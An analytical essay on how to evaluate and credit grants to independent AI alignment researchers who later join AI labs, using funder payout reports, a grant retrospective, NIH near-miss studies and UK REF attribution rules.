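# Crediting independent alignment research when the researchers later join AI labs

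## Independent alignment research and the questions asked of its record

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. Some of it is theoretical, such as attempts to define mathematically what it means for a machine to have a goal. Researchers also run experiments. Some examine a trained model's internal computations to learn what they represent, which is called interpretability. Others test whether a model behaves differently when nobody seems to be checking.

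Much alignment research is done at labs, the companies that train frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Universities and non-profit research organisations also do some. Independent researchers work outside any institution, supported by a personal grant, a stipend or savings, with no employer to direct their work.

AI labs have hired a number of independent alignment researchers, and both sides of the argument over whether grants to individuals are worth making cite their careers, because the same career fits either view. Supporters say the grants reached good researchers before any lab did, while sceptics say some lab would have hired these people anyway and that they did better work once they had a salary, a team and plenty of computing power.

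Two grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report illustrate the work. John Wentworth received $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds studying the same world will arrive at the same high-level concepts. Wentworth already had a reputation in the field, and four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. Adam Shimi, who had recently finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing, received $60,000 for a year of research, including work on what it means for a system to be goal-directed.

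Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the Shimi grant, was generally wary of long independent projects because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception partly because Shimi had research experience and about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shimi also wanted a job at an organisation and had struggled to find one during the pandemic, so the grant was partly a bridge to employment from the start.

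### Who pays

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. It closed in August 2026. Lowe Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, put its lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million. These totals include grants for pandemic research, doctoral study, conferences and YouTube videos, so they overstate the fund's support for independent alignment researchers.

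According to figures in Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), applications to the fund roughly quadrupled between 2020 and the year to March 2023, and grants rose nearly eightfold. The newest full count is in the fund's payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

| Period | Applications | Grants | Money | Share funded | Counted by |
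|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million | 16% | Bergal |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million | 30% | Bergal |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 approved, 141 paid | $5.4 million | 19% | Zhang and colleagues |

The share of applications funded is only a rough figure. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported 327 grants paid between January 2022 and April 2023 and an acceptance rate of 37.4%. Those figures imply roughly 900 applications in sixteen months, but Bergal counted 878 in about a year. Some applications, perhaps the withdrawn or undecided ones, must have been treated differently in the two tallies. For 2025 there is only an estimate of about $3 million, from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of public figures. The bulletin notes that the fund had not posted a payout report in a long time.

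Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023), in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, describe how the Long-Term Future Fund decided which applications to fund. One manager, the principal investigator, weighed an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it, and if the average cleared a threshold, the fund made the grant. Managers mostly wanted to know which side of the threshold an application fell on, so scores far from it were imprecise. When managers disagreed, according to Zhang and colleagues, the fund leaned towards making the grant if one was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that enthusiasm is better than consensus at identifying rare big successes.

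The people doing this scoring had other jobs. Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that it deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded. Bergal estimated that they spent three to ten hours a week on the fund, and said that most applications went to only one manager before the chair gave a second opinion. A former manager, replying to Bergal, said the managers relied heavily on personal networks. From January 2022 to April 2023 the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer.

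The threshold changed with the available funding. It stood at 2.0 until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had financed many such projects, collapsed. It then rose to 2.5, and to 2.9 by August 2023. Zhang and Parikh describe a common borderline case in which a recent graduate of a strong university, with some signs of commitment, asks for a stipend to do independent research that the managers do not find especially compelling. Zhang guessed that the median application of this sort scored just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so the same graduate with the same proposal could have received a grant in October 2022 but been rejected in December.

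The stipends were modest next to a lab salary. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a December 2024 essay by one of the fund's managers, puts the typical figure at about $100,000 a year. The essay also gives a reason for paying stipends that has little to do with research output: people outside the labs may be freer to say that a lab is behaving irresponsibly, and someone who wants a job at a lab has reason to keep quiet.

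Other funders work at very different scales. The largest is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 in 226 public grants, an average of close to $1.8 million. Most of that money is out of reach for one person with a research idea, but Coefficient Giving also runs a programme for individuals that covers independent study and career transitions. Manifund, a public funding website, gives budgets to selected people, called regrantors, who decide which grants to make. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that by mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. One recent grant provided $32,000 for a three-month transition into AI safety research and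 software engineering.

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, takes applications from individuals at any time, has full-time staff, and expects its grants to typically be below $150,000. Lightcone Commons, a platform that planned to direct about $20 million in its first round, also accepts individuals. Labs fund some outside research too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says £5.6 million of the £27 million behind The Alignment Project comes from OpenAI.

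### From grant to lab

A common route now starts with a fellowship programme, a fixed-term scheme that gives selected researchers a mentor, a stipend and colleagues. Examples include MATS and Pivotal, which runs for nine weeks in London. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists Google DeepMind among the places where former fellows have gone to work. A fellow writes a research paper, perhaps a first one, under the mentor's supervision. When the programme ends, often with the research half done, the fellow looks for funding to continue.

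More than two-thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, which considers many or most of those applications competitive. Fellows used the grants to do research and to build a track record they could show employers. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one questioner quotes the fund's explanation that its shortage of money that year was partly due to the number of MATS participants who wanted to continue their projects.

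Independent researchers sometimes later take lab jobs working on the same topic. The fund supported several independent researchers studying sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a language model's internal activity into pieces that a person can interpret. Zhang and colleagues write that Zhang believed, but had not established, that Anthropic later hired some of them to continue this work.

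Grantees' alternatives have also changed over time. In 2021 Shimi could not find a position. By the end of 2024, according to the same fund manager, employers had become willing to hire junior researchers earlier and train them on the job. Two equally good researchers, one funded in 2021 and the other in 2026, would therefore have had different alternatives to a grant.

### Four questions and three conditions

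People who cite these careers for or against independent work tend to run four questions together:

1. How much good work did the grantees do?
2. How much of that work did the grant cause?
3. Would the same people have done better as employees?
4. Which institution deserves the credit?

A little notation keeps them apart. Take one person and one stretch of time, say the year of the grant, and let Y stand for the value of the research that the person produces in it. Nobody has a good unit for Y, but the argument only needs comparisons. Y has a possible value under each of three conditions:

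- Y(grant) is what the person produces on the grant.
- Y(job) is what the same person would produce in the same year as an employee of a lab.
- Y(neither) is what the person would produce with neither the grant nor a lab job. This is seldom zero. It could mean a year on savings, another funder's money, a PhD, or research in the evenings after a programming job.

For somebody who took the grant, Y(job) and Y(neither) are counterfactuals. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one stated thing, such as the grant, had been different.

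The amount of good work that grantees did is the sum of Y(grant) over all of them, including the ones who produced nothing. How much the grant caused is a difference:

grant effect = Y(grant) − Y(neither)

And the case for independence over employment is another difference:

advantage of independence = Y(grant) − Y(job)

Invented numbers show how much these can differ. Suppose Y(grant) is 10, Y(neither) is 4 and Y(job) is 13. The grant effect is 6, which may be excellent value, but the person would have produced 3 more at a lab. The funder was right to pay if no lab was offering a job, and the sceptic is right that the person belonged at a lab. If only Y(neither) changes, from 4 to 9, the grant effect drops to 1. The papers and the hiring lab stay the same, so an outsider can't see the change, because only the 10 is visible to them.

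Everyone lives through a given year once, under one condition, so we can observe at most one of the three values for each person. Comparing the work a researcher did on a grant in 2023 with the work they did in a lab job in 2025 doesn't solve this, because it gives Y(grant) for 2023 and Y(job) for 2025. By 2025 the researcher has two more years of experience, and the models and tools have improved for everyone. If the later work is better, the lab may deserve some of the credit or none.

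The limited evidence on Y(neither) suggests that it is often well above zero. Coefficient Giving says in its *Career development and transition funding* that it wants to make grants only where its money "would make a difference", and may turn down good applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere. Bryce Cai, a recipient profiled there who now works at the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, estimates that without the grant the move into AI safety would have come several months later. Such a delay matters, but much less than a lost career. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, Gleave similarly guessed that grants to PhD students had most often brought forward their entry into a PhD programme without altering their long-run path. His guess is easier to believe because it plays down the effect of his own fund's grants, but it is still a guess, and it concerns students more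 than independent researchers.

Some applicants hold a job offer from a lab while they wait for the funder's answer, and take the job if the funder says no. For them, "without the grant" means the job, not "neither". The grant changes their output by Y(grant) − Y(job), so asking what the grant caused becomes asking whether they would have done better employed. For an applicant like Shimi, with no job offer, the two questions stay separate. To know what its grants achieved, a funder has to know which applicants had offers.

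A later job at a lab bears on each of the four questions differently. It adds nothing to the work done on the grant. At most it is a sign of quality, since a lab with many applicants thought the person worth hiring, but the lab was judging the person's promise as much as the grant-funded research. Work done at the lab counts towards the grant's results only if the funder has said that it was paying for a career as well as a year of research. In that case, Y and Y(neither) have to cover the same longer period, and Y(neither) has to include any lab job that the person would have got without the grant. Funders who count the later career in Y but leave it out of Y(neither) will overstate their effect.

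The researcher's job at a lab is consistent with the grant having had a large effect or a small one. Perhaps the grant gave the researcher the results that got them through the interview, in which case Y(neither) was low. Or perhaps anyone that good would have done well regardless, and Y(neither) was nearly as high as Y(grant).

The move also shows that the lab wanted the researcher when it made the offer and that the researcher was willing to go. It doesn't settle whether the person should have been an employee from the start, because nobody knows whether the lab would have made the same offer two years earlier, before there was any independent work to look at. If it would not have, employment was not a real alternative during the grant, however high Y(job) might have been.

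The job matters a good deal for credit because it adds another institution with a claim to it. But credit is a different sort of question from the other three, because even someone who knew Y(grant), Y(job) and Y(neither) for every grantee would still have to decide how to divide credit for a result that needed both the grant and the lab.

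## Researchers missing from the record

A tally of what grantees produced has to include those who produced nothing, who are the hardest to find. Some leave the field and stop posting. Others join a lab, and people soon stop thinking of them as independent researchers. Leaving these people out is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain visible. In finance, for example, a table of mutual funds makes the industry look better than it was if it omits the funds that closed.

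The mutual funds that disappear are mostly failures, so the surviving funds make the group look better than it was. Independent research loses its successes as well as its failures, because a grantee who got nowhere may quit and a lab may hire one who did very well.

Suppose a funder paid 100 people for a year of research, and that somebody could put a number on the value of what each of them did in that year. Three years later, labs have hired 20 of them, whose work on the grant was worth 10 on average. Another 40 are still independent, with an average of 2. The last 40 have left the field, and their average was 1. These numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The average for the whole cohort is

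(20 × 10 + 40 × 2 + 40 × 1) ÷ 100 = 3.2

Someone who sees only part of the cohort will get a different answer.

| Who gets counted | People | Average value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 3.2 | none |
| Lab hires only | 20 | 10 | +6.8 |
| Current independents only | 40 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Everyone still in the field | 60 | 4.7 | +1.5 |

The errors follow a rule:

error = share of people missing × (average of those counted − average of those missing)

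Counting only current independents misses 60 people out of 100. Those 60 average 4, because the lab hires raise their average, while the people counted average 2, so the error is 0.6 × (2 − 4) = −1.2. Counting everyone still in the field misses 40 people, who average 1, while the people counted average 4.7, so the error is 0.4 × (4.7 − 1), or about +1.5. To tell whether a record's average is too high or too low, we therefore need to know who left, not just how many people are missing.

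Lab hiring can also make independent research look worse over time, even if nobody's research gets worse. The 60 people who stayed in the field averaged 4.7 before the labs hired anyone, and the 40 who are still independent average 2. A sceptic who looks at today's independent researchers finds an average of 2, while a supporter who lists the grantees now working at labs finds an average of 10, and each may be right about the people they are looking at. Even the 3.2 is only an average of Y(grant), so it doesn't measure the effect of the grant.

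### Twenty-three grants, two years later

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed a cohort of grantees to explore whether more projects of this kind could be evaluated. He chose the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched for each one on Google and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites where people in this community post their work. He then sorted the grants by how well they had gone.

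He mostly avoided contacting the grantees, partly to save time and partly to find out how much an outsider could learn without asking. He wanted 80% of the value of a full evaluation for 20% of the time. He left out five further grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. He did not want to judge people using what they had told him privately before anyone had mentioned an evaluation.

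| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | | $803,650 | |

The last category has six grants, as many as the first, and accounts for more money than any other. Its grants averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the other 17, so the search found nothing on some of the fund's larger grants.

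Eleven grants met or beat expectations, but the success rate depends on what we assume about the six grants with very little information. Assuming that all six failed gives a lower bound, and assuming that all six succeeded gives an upper bound. Assuming that they did about as well as the rest gives an estimate between the two.

| Assumption about the six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
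|---|---|---|
| All failed | 11 of 23, or 48% | 41% |
| Succeeded as often as the others | 11 of 17, or 65% | 63% |
| All succeeded | 17 of 23, or 74% | 76% |

The 65% covers only the grants that somebody managed to judge. Leaving out the unknown grants means assuming that they succeeded as often as the others, but successful projects are usually easier to find online than unsuccessful ones. Adding back the five grants with a conflict of interest widens the bounds further, to between 39% and 79% of 28 grants.

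Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure. He then followed up on some of the quiet grantees and found that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. The assumption behind the 48% is therefore probably too harsh. However, he does not say how many grantees this applied to, and an unpublished result may still fall short of what the fund had hoped for. The true figure seems most likely to be between 48% and 65%.

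For one of the two assessments he published, Sempere contacted the grant recipient directly. The fund had given $50,000 to Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow. Sempere could not easily evaluate the hub, whose website is in Russian, so he wrote to its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin. Matyuhin replied in some detail that the grant had kept the hub going until 2020, after which it could support itself. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. Without the reply, this outcome might also have been missing from the record, but the evidence for it came largely from the person who had received the money.

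Neither of the published examples is alignment research. One is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment and whose average audience per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. The 48% success rate therefore covers a mixed batch of small grants, and readers can't work out the rate for independent researchers alone from the table.

The table also treats all successes alike. A grant that slightly beat expectations and one that opened up a new line of research would both sit in the top row. Funders of early-stage work expect that difference to matter enormously. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin writes that most grants of this type will return little or nothing and that the occasional big success makes up for the rest. If that is right, missing one person can matter more than missing thirty. Suppose one of the 40 people who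 left the field in the invented cohort had written something worth 100, which nobody noticed. The cohort's average would be 4.2 instead of 3.2.

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, below even the pessimistic 48%. He may have been thinking of the money, or applying a stricter standard than his own categories. He found the rate intuitively disappointing, but added that it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. A funder looking for rare big successes should expect many failures, so a low rate is a weak criticism unless the successes were also small.

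### Why the individual verdicts stayed private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant he evaluated and showed them to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He decided not to publish them because people might find an evaluation they hadn't asked for unfair or stressful. Someone who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could lead others to treat them poorly. He thought most of the grantees had taken reasonable risks that happened not to work out. His judgements were also fairly speculative, and a mistake would most hurt the person it was about.

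These are good reasons, and they will apply to almost any evaluation of grants to individuals. But discretion also prevents outsiders from checking whether the six unknown grants really left so little trace, or seeing which of the 23 grantees later joined a lab. And because few people mind having their successes published, it mostly hides failures. The write-up of Miles, for example, didn't make him look bad, because his figures were public and good.

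There is also a limit to how far the review's findings generalize. The Long-Term Future Fund went on to make more than 820 grants, so the 23 are under 3% of the total. Commenters on the review pointed out that the fund had already changed considerably by 2021. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh says the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. If he is right, results from 2018 and 2019 are weak evidence about grants that other managers made in 2023.

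### Grants and people nobody counts

Sempere began with a list of grants, so his table included even grantees who had gone silent. Much of the other evidence lacks such a list, so people can be missing from it without anyone noticing.

Bergal explains in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she made two changes to the fund's reporting while she chaired it. She stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and the fund listed its grants in a database instead. She also let some grants go unreported altogether. Between January 2022 and April 2023, these grants made up 11% of the money the fund recommended.

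An 11% gap has a limited effect on an estimate of the success rate. If 60% of the reported money had gone to successful projects, the figure for all the money would be between 53% and 64%. Sempere left a much wider range, because the outcome was unclear for 36% of the money. It is harder to guess whether the gap makes the success rate look too high or too low. Bergal believed that optional reporting gave the fund access to better opportunities. If so, the public record may leave out some of its stronger grants, but nobody outside the fund can check this. She knowingly accepted a less complete record because she cared more about making good grants than about adding to public knowledge.

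The Transformative AI Fund plans to keep private grants out of its public database but include them in the totals of its quarterly reports, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It promised the first report before the end of 2026. The totals would let readers see how many grants there were and how much they cost, even without knowing who received them.

Funders also publish lists of their favourites. Bergal names seven grantees that stand out to her:

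- Manifold Markets, a prediction market
- AXRP, a podcast about alignment research
- Robert Miles
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project
- David Krueger, an academic AI safety researcher
- Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment
- SERI MATS, as the MATS fellowship was then known

The list is decent evidence that the fund made some good grants. If a few successes account for most of the value, it may even cover a large part of what the fund achieved. But it can't show how well the average grant did, because it leaves out what the other grants cost and produced. It includes few people doing independent alignment research. Miles is also one of Sempere's two published examples, so the same success appears in both documents.

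Surveys leave out people who choose not to respond. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as evidence about the upper end of the programme's impact. Response rates to such surveys are low enough to allow this kind of skew, with 46% responding to one MATS alumni survey.

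The same analysis also errs in the opposite direction by counting alumni who skipped the question about later funding as having received none. The figures for individual cohorts are also very small, from 4 to 20 people, and some are hard to believe. At least half of the respondents in every cohort, and all of them in two cohorts, are listed as working at a frontier lab. A skewed sample could partly explain this, but a mistake in classifying employers seems at least as likely.

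For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay avoided survey response bias by collecting the public LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowship programmes, including MATS, Pivotal and the AI policy programme GovAI. He found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He worked quickly, used AI tools and relied on his own judgement of which jobs counted as AI safety, so he asks readers to treat the results as directional.

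The data include only fellows who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimates that between a third and a half of all alumni did. Suppose half did, and 80% of those are still in the field. The share of all alumni still in the field would then be 40% if everyone missing from the data had left, and 90% if they had all stayed. With only a third of alumni in the data, the bounds are 27% and 93%.

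Those are extreme cases, and the truth is surely far from both. Still, the bounds are much wider than those for Sempere's 23 grants, even though Clay looked at about 28 times as many people. A bigger sample doesn't help if the people missing from it differ from the people in it.

A commenter on *Where do AI safety fellows go* noticed that Clay had found only 218 MATS profiles, while MATS claimed 446 alumni. The commenter suggested that some of the missing alumni may have left AI safety and dropped MATS from their profiles because new employers wouldn't recognise it. Others may have become senior enough in the field to remove it, perhaps to get fewer messages from strangers. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely, and it probably is, which would make the 80% figure too high. But the second would hide some of the programme's most successful people, much as lab hiring hides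 the strongest members of a cohort of independent researchers.

Clay was somewhat encouraged to find that the average fellowship's retention was in line with that of MATS. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the MATS figure also relies on alumni who are easy to reach, because two records that miss the same people will tend to agree whatever the true figure is.

### Near misses at the National Institutes of Health

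Nobody has published complete records for alignment grantees and rejected applicants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has complete records for its own applicants. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) used these records in *Early-career setback and future career impact* to measure how many people go missing after a funding decision and to test how much their absence matters.

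They looked at early-career scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, a grant averaging $1.3 million over five years. They kept only the 561 near winners, who scored just above the funding line, and the 623 near misses, who scored just below it. Before the decision, the two groups looked alike on all eleven characteristics that the study compared, including past papers, citations and the reputation of their institutions. The records covered the ten years after the decision.

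One year after the decision, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses than among near winners, and the gap was about the same in the seventh year. Wang and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares outcomes on either side of a cutoff, to estimate that a near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years.

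A scientist counts as vanished here if they neither applied for nor held an NIH grant after the period in question. This would include someone who left to run a research group at a drug company, just as a grantee who joins an AI lab may drop out of a grantmaker's files. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people with PhDs who leave science go disproportionately to large employers that pay well.

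Near misses and near winners who remained active published about the same number of papers each, but surprisingly, the near misses' papers were more likely to be hits, meaning that they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% for near winners. Anyone who looked only at the researchers who remained active might conclude that being turned down by the NIH had helped the near misses.

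Counting everyone who applied could change that impression considerably. Suppose that 80% of near winners and 68% of near misses stayed active, and that each active researcher wrote ten papers while those who left wrote none. These figures are invented, apart from the hit rates and the rough size of the gap in who stayed active. Out of 100 near winners, 80 would stay and write 800 papers, about 106 of them hits. Out of 100 near misses, 68 would stay and write 680 papers, about 109 of them hits. The near misses' advantage would shrink from 21% per paper to 3% per applicant.

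### The trimming test

There was an obvious explanation for the higher hit rate. If rejection drove out weaker scientists, the near misses who remained would be a more select group than the near winners, even if rejection had improved nobody's work. Wang and colleagues tested this by trimming the near winners:

1. They worked out what share of each group had stayed active. It was higher for the near winners.
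2. They removed near winners from the data until the two shares were equal.
3. They chose whom to remove by looking at how people's careers had turned out, and took out those with the fewest hits and the most papers.
4. They calculated the near winners' hit rate again and compared it with that of the near misses, whom they had left alone.

The third step raises the near winners' hit rate a lot. Suppose ten near winners wrote 200 papers, of which 26 were hits, a rate of 13%. If one of them wrote 40 of those papers and had only one hit, removing that person leaves 25 hits in 160 papers, a rate of 15.6%.

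Trimming helped the near winners, but the odds that a paper was a hit were still 1.17 times as high for near misses. Before trimming, the ratio was 1.25 for the first five years and 1.19 for the next five. The near misses also kept their lead in average citations.

Wang and colleagues concluded that attrition might explain part of the gap but not all of it. The gap had remained even after they removed the near winners with the poorest records, a test that assumed something close to the worst about the extra near misses who left. They reasoned that losing a similar share of ordinary near misses shouldn't have been enough to create the gap. They took the remaining gap as a sign that the setback had improved the people who persevered.

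A further check in the paper's supplement supported the same conclusion. In both groups, the scientists who left had weaker earlier records than those who stayed. But among those who stayed, Wang and colleagues found no measurable difference between the near misses and the near winners in their records before the decision. If rejection had filtered people much more harshly by ability, the near misses who stayed should have had stronger earlier records than the near winners who stayed.

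The result is less certain for the number of hits per person, which is closer to what a funder cares about. Near misses who stayed had about 19% more hits each over ten years, but with groups of this size, a difference that large could be chance (p = 0.107).

Attrition can also bias the comparison in a way the trimming test doesn't correct, because the test matches how many people left each group, but people may have left the two groups for different reasons. Suppose there are ten near misses and ten near winners, and the later work in each group is worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Both groups average 5.5, so rejection has had no effect on anyone's work. If near misses apply again only when their work has been going well, the bottom three drop out and the remaining seven average 7. Among the near winners, suppose two people whose work is worth 5 and 6 leave for unrelated reasons. The other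 eight still average 5.5.

Trimming removes the weakest of those eight, who is worth 1, leaving seven people in each group. The near winners' average rises to 6.1, still below the near misses' 7. The remaining gap comes entirely from who stayed. Comparing people's earlier records might not reveal this either, because the near misses who stayed in the system did so because of how things went after the rejection.

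Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, think that something like this happened. They repeated the comparison across fourteen funding programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. The near misses' advantage appeared again near the funding line, but it was not consistent across funders or statistical models, and it did not extend to applicants in general. To explain the advantage, they suggest that rejected applicants are especially likely to apply again if their work is heavily cited. One of the paper's public reviewers read its supplementary results as showing that the effect came from just one funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

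Wang and colleagues partly answer this in their supplement. They repeated their analysis counting scientists as active if they published at least one paper during the period, and the near misses still did better. Selection through new grant applications can't easily explain that result. On balance, though, the newer evidence makes it doubtful that rejection improves people's work, and selective staying seems to explain much of the difference. Near misses dropped out at a higher rate whichever explanation is right.

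Similar selection probably affects rejected applicants in alignment research. Someone the Long-Term Future Fund rejected in 2022 who is still doing alignment research in 2026 most likely had savings, another funder or early results that made it worth continuing. Comparing today's grantees with these applicants would make the grants look less useful than they were, because the comparison would leave out people who quit when they didn't get funding.

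## Who is credited after a researcher is hired

When a lab hires an independent researcher, credit for the researcher's earlier work can move to the lab in two ways. First, anyone who tallies research by institution needs an attribution rule, a stated rule for which institution a piece of research counts for. Some of these rules count a paper for its author's new employer after the author changes jobs. Second, people may judge an old paper more generously, or read it for the first time, once they know that its author works at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

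### Five papers and four rules

Suppose a researcher spends a year on a grant and then joins a lab. By the time somebody evaluates the grant, the researcher has written five papers. They finished and posted papers A and B during the grant. They also finished the work for paper C during the grant, but posted it a few weeks after starting at the lab and listed the lab as their affiliation. They did all the work for papers D and E at the lab.

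An evaluator could use any of four rules to count these papers.

| Attribution rule | Grant | Lab | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed affiliation | 2 | 3 | A paper counts for the institution named on it, or for the grant if the author was independent |
| Place of work | 3 | 2 | A paper counts for wherever the author did the research |
| Current employer | 0 | 5 | Every paper counts for whoever employs the author today |
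| Both may claim | 3 | 5 | The grant counts the work it paid for, and the lab counts everything by its employee |

Every row covers the same research. Crediting by printed affiliation and crediting by place of work differ only for paper C, but that changes whether the grant or the lab gets more credit.

Printed affiliation is the easiest rule to apply, because anyone can look at the paper. But the result depends on when the author posted it, and some forum posts list no affiliation. Place of work is closest to Y(grant), the value of what the person produced during the grant, so it suits someone who wants to evaluate the grant. It takes more effort to apply, because often only the researcher knows when the work happened, and one project can span both jobs, as may have happened with some of the sparse autoencoder research that the Long-Term Future Fund supported.

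Under the current-employer rule, a funder can lose credit for most of the work it paid for. In the previous section's invented cohort of 100 grantees, the research done on grants was worth 320 in total, of which the 20 later lab hires produced 200. The rule credits that 200 to labs, 80 to today's independent researchers, and 40 to employers outside the field, so independent research gets credit for a quarter of what it produced. Anyone who credits influential alignment papers to the places where the people who wrote them work now is using this rule, perhaps without meaning to.

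Labs could also lose credit under it. If our researcher left for a second lab, that lab would get credit for all five papers, including the two the first lab paid for.

Letting both sides claim the same paper avoids this, but it produces eight claims on five papers. The overlap is harmless if we only want to know whether the grant led to anything, but adding up every institution's totals overstates the amount of research, here by 60%.

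### How British universities handle the same problem

UK universities have argued about these rules for years because public money depends on them. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of university research, took place in 2014 and 2021, with the next results due in December 2029. REF results inform the allocation of around £2 billion a year, according to the team running the next round (REF 2029, 2026).

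Universities submit papers, books, software and other outputs, and expert panels grade them. Outputs make up 55% of the overall score in the 2029 round, according to the REF 2029 (2025) overview. A department submits 2.5 outputs for every full-time-equivalent researcher, so a new hire's long publication list doesn't increase the number it submits. But if the rules let the department count the hire's earlier papers, it could replace weak outputs with better ones.

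Under the 2014 rules, a paper was credited entirely to the university where its author worked on a set date, according to James Coe, writing for the higher education site Wonkhe. This current-employer rule made credit portable, meaning that credit for past work moved with the researcher to the new employer. David Sweeney was research director at HEFCE, the body that funded universities in England, when he wrote the 2017 article *Credit for research outputs should go to the originating institution*. He points out that a university could employ someone for many years and lose all credit for their papers if they left the day before the deadline.

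A 2016 review led by the economist Nicholas Stern recommended ending portability. Sweeney gives two of its reasons:

- A university might spend heavily on recruiting a researcher and setting up their work, only for another university to collect the reward. That discourages long-term investment.
- Researchers with an offer from elsewhere could get their own university to pay them extra to stay, because it would otherwise lose their papers. The review called this "rent-seeking by individuals".

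The review also expected the change to help smaller universities whose strong teams had been targets for poaching.

Most respondents to HEFCE's consultation disagreed. They worried that researchers would find it harder to move and would delay publishing until they had changed jobs, and that early-career researchers and new departments would suffer. They also pointed out that it can be hard to tell which university a piece of research came from. Many objected to changing the rules halfway through an assessment period, when universities had already hired people under the old ones.

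HEFCE agreed with Stern in principle but accepted that a retrospective change would be unfair. Sweeney therefore proposed a temporary compromise that would give both the old and new universities full credit. The main alternative would have set different rules for people hired before and after a certain date and let the later group take perhaps two papers with them, but people who heard the details were put off by the complexity. Sweeney argued that double counting already happened, since universities received full credit for papers their staff had written with people elsewhere.

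The 2021 REF round let both universities submit work by a researcher who had moved between them. Wonkhe's *Portability within REF remains key to fairness* defends this as fair because the first university supported the research and the second was investing in the researcher's future work. That is a reasonable argument for rewarding both universities, but a weaker one about who produced the paper, since investment in future research did not contribute to the existing work.

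### The 2029 rules

For the next round, a university can submit a paper only if it has a "substantive link" to the research. REF 2029 (2025) sets out the test in its rules on outputs. An author who made a significant contribution must have had a job at the university that meets three conditions:

1. It was at least a fifth of full time and lasted at least 12 months without a break.
2. The job description explicitly included research.
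3. The person held the job either when the paper first became public or while doing the research, which for most papers means within the two years before publication.

A job that starts after publication doesn't count. Dementia Researcher's *REF 2029 Guidance* (2026) confirms that the final guidance, published on 11 November 2026, keeps this rule.

If the researcher with five papers had moved between two universities, the first could submit papers A and B, which came out while the researcher worked there. It could also submit C if the paper appeared within two years of the research. The second could submit D and E, and it seems to qualify for C too, because it employed the author when C came out. Each university could therefore claim three papers, including C. Under this test, credit goes mostly to the university where the research was done, but the new employer shares credit for work that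 was still unpublished at the time of the move.

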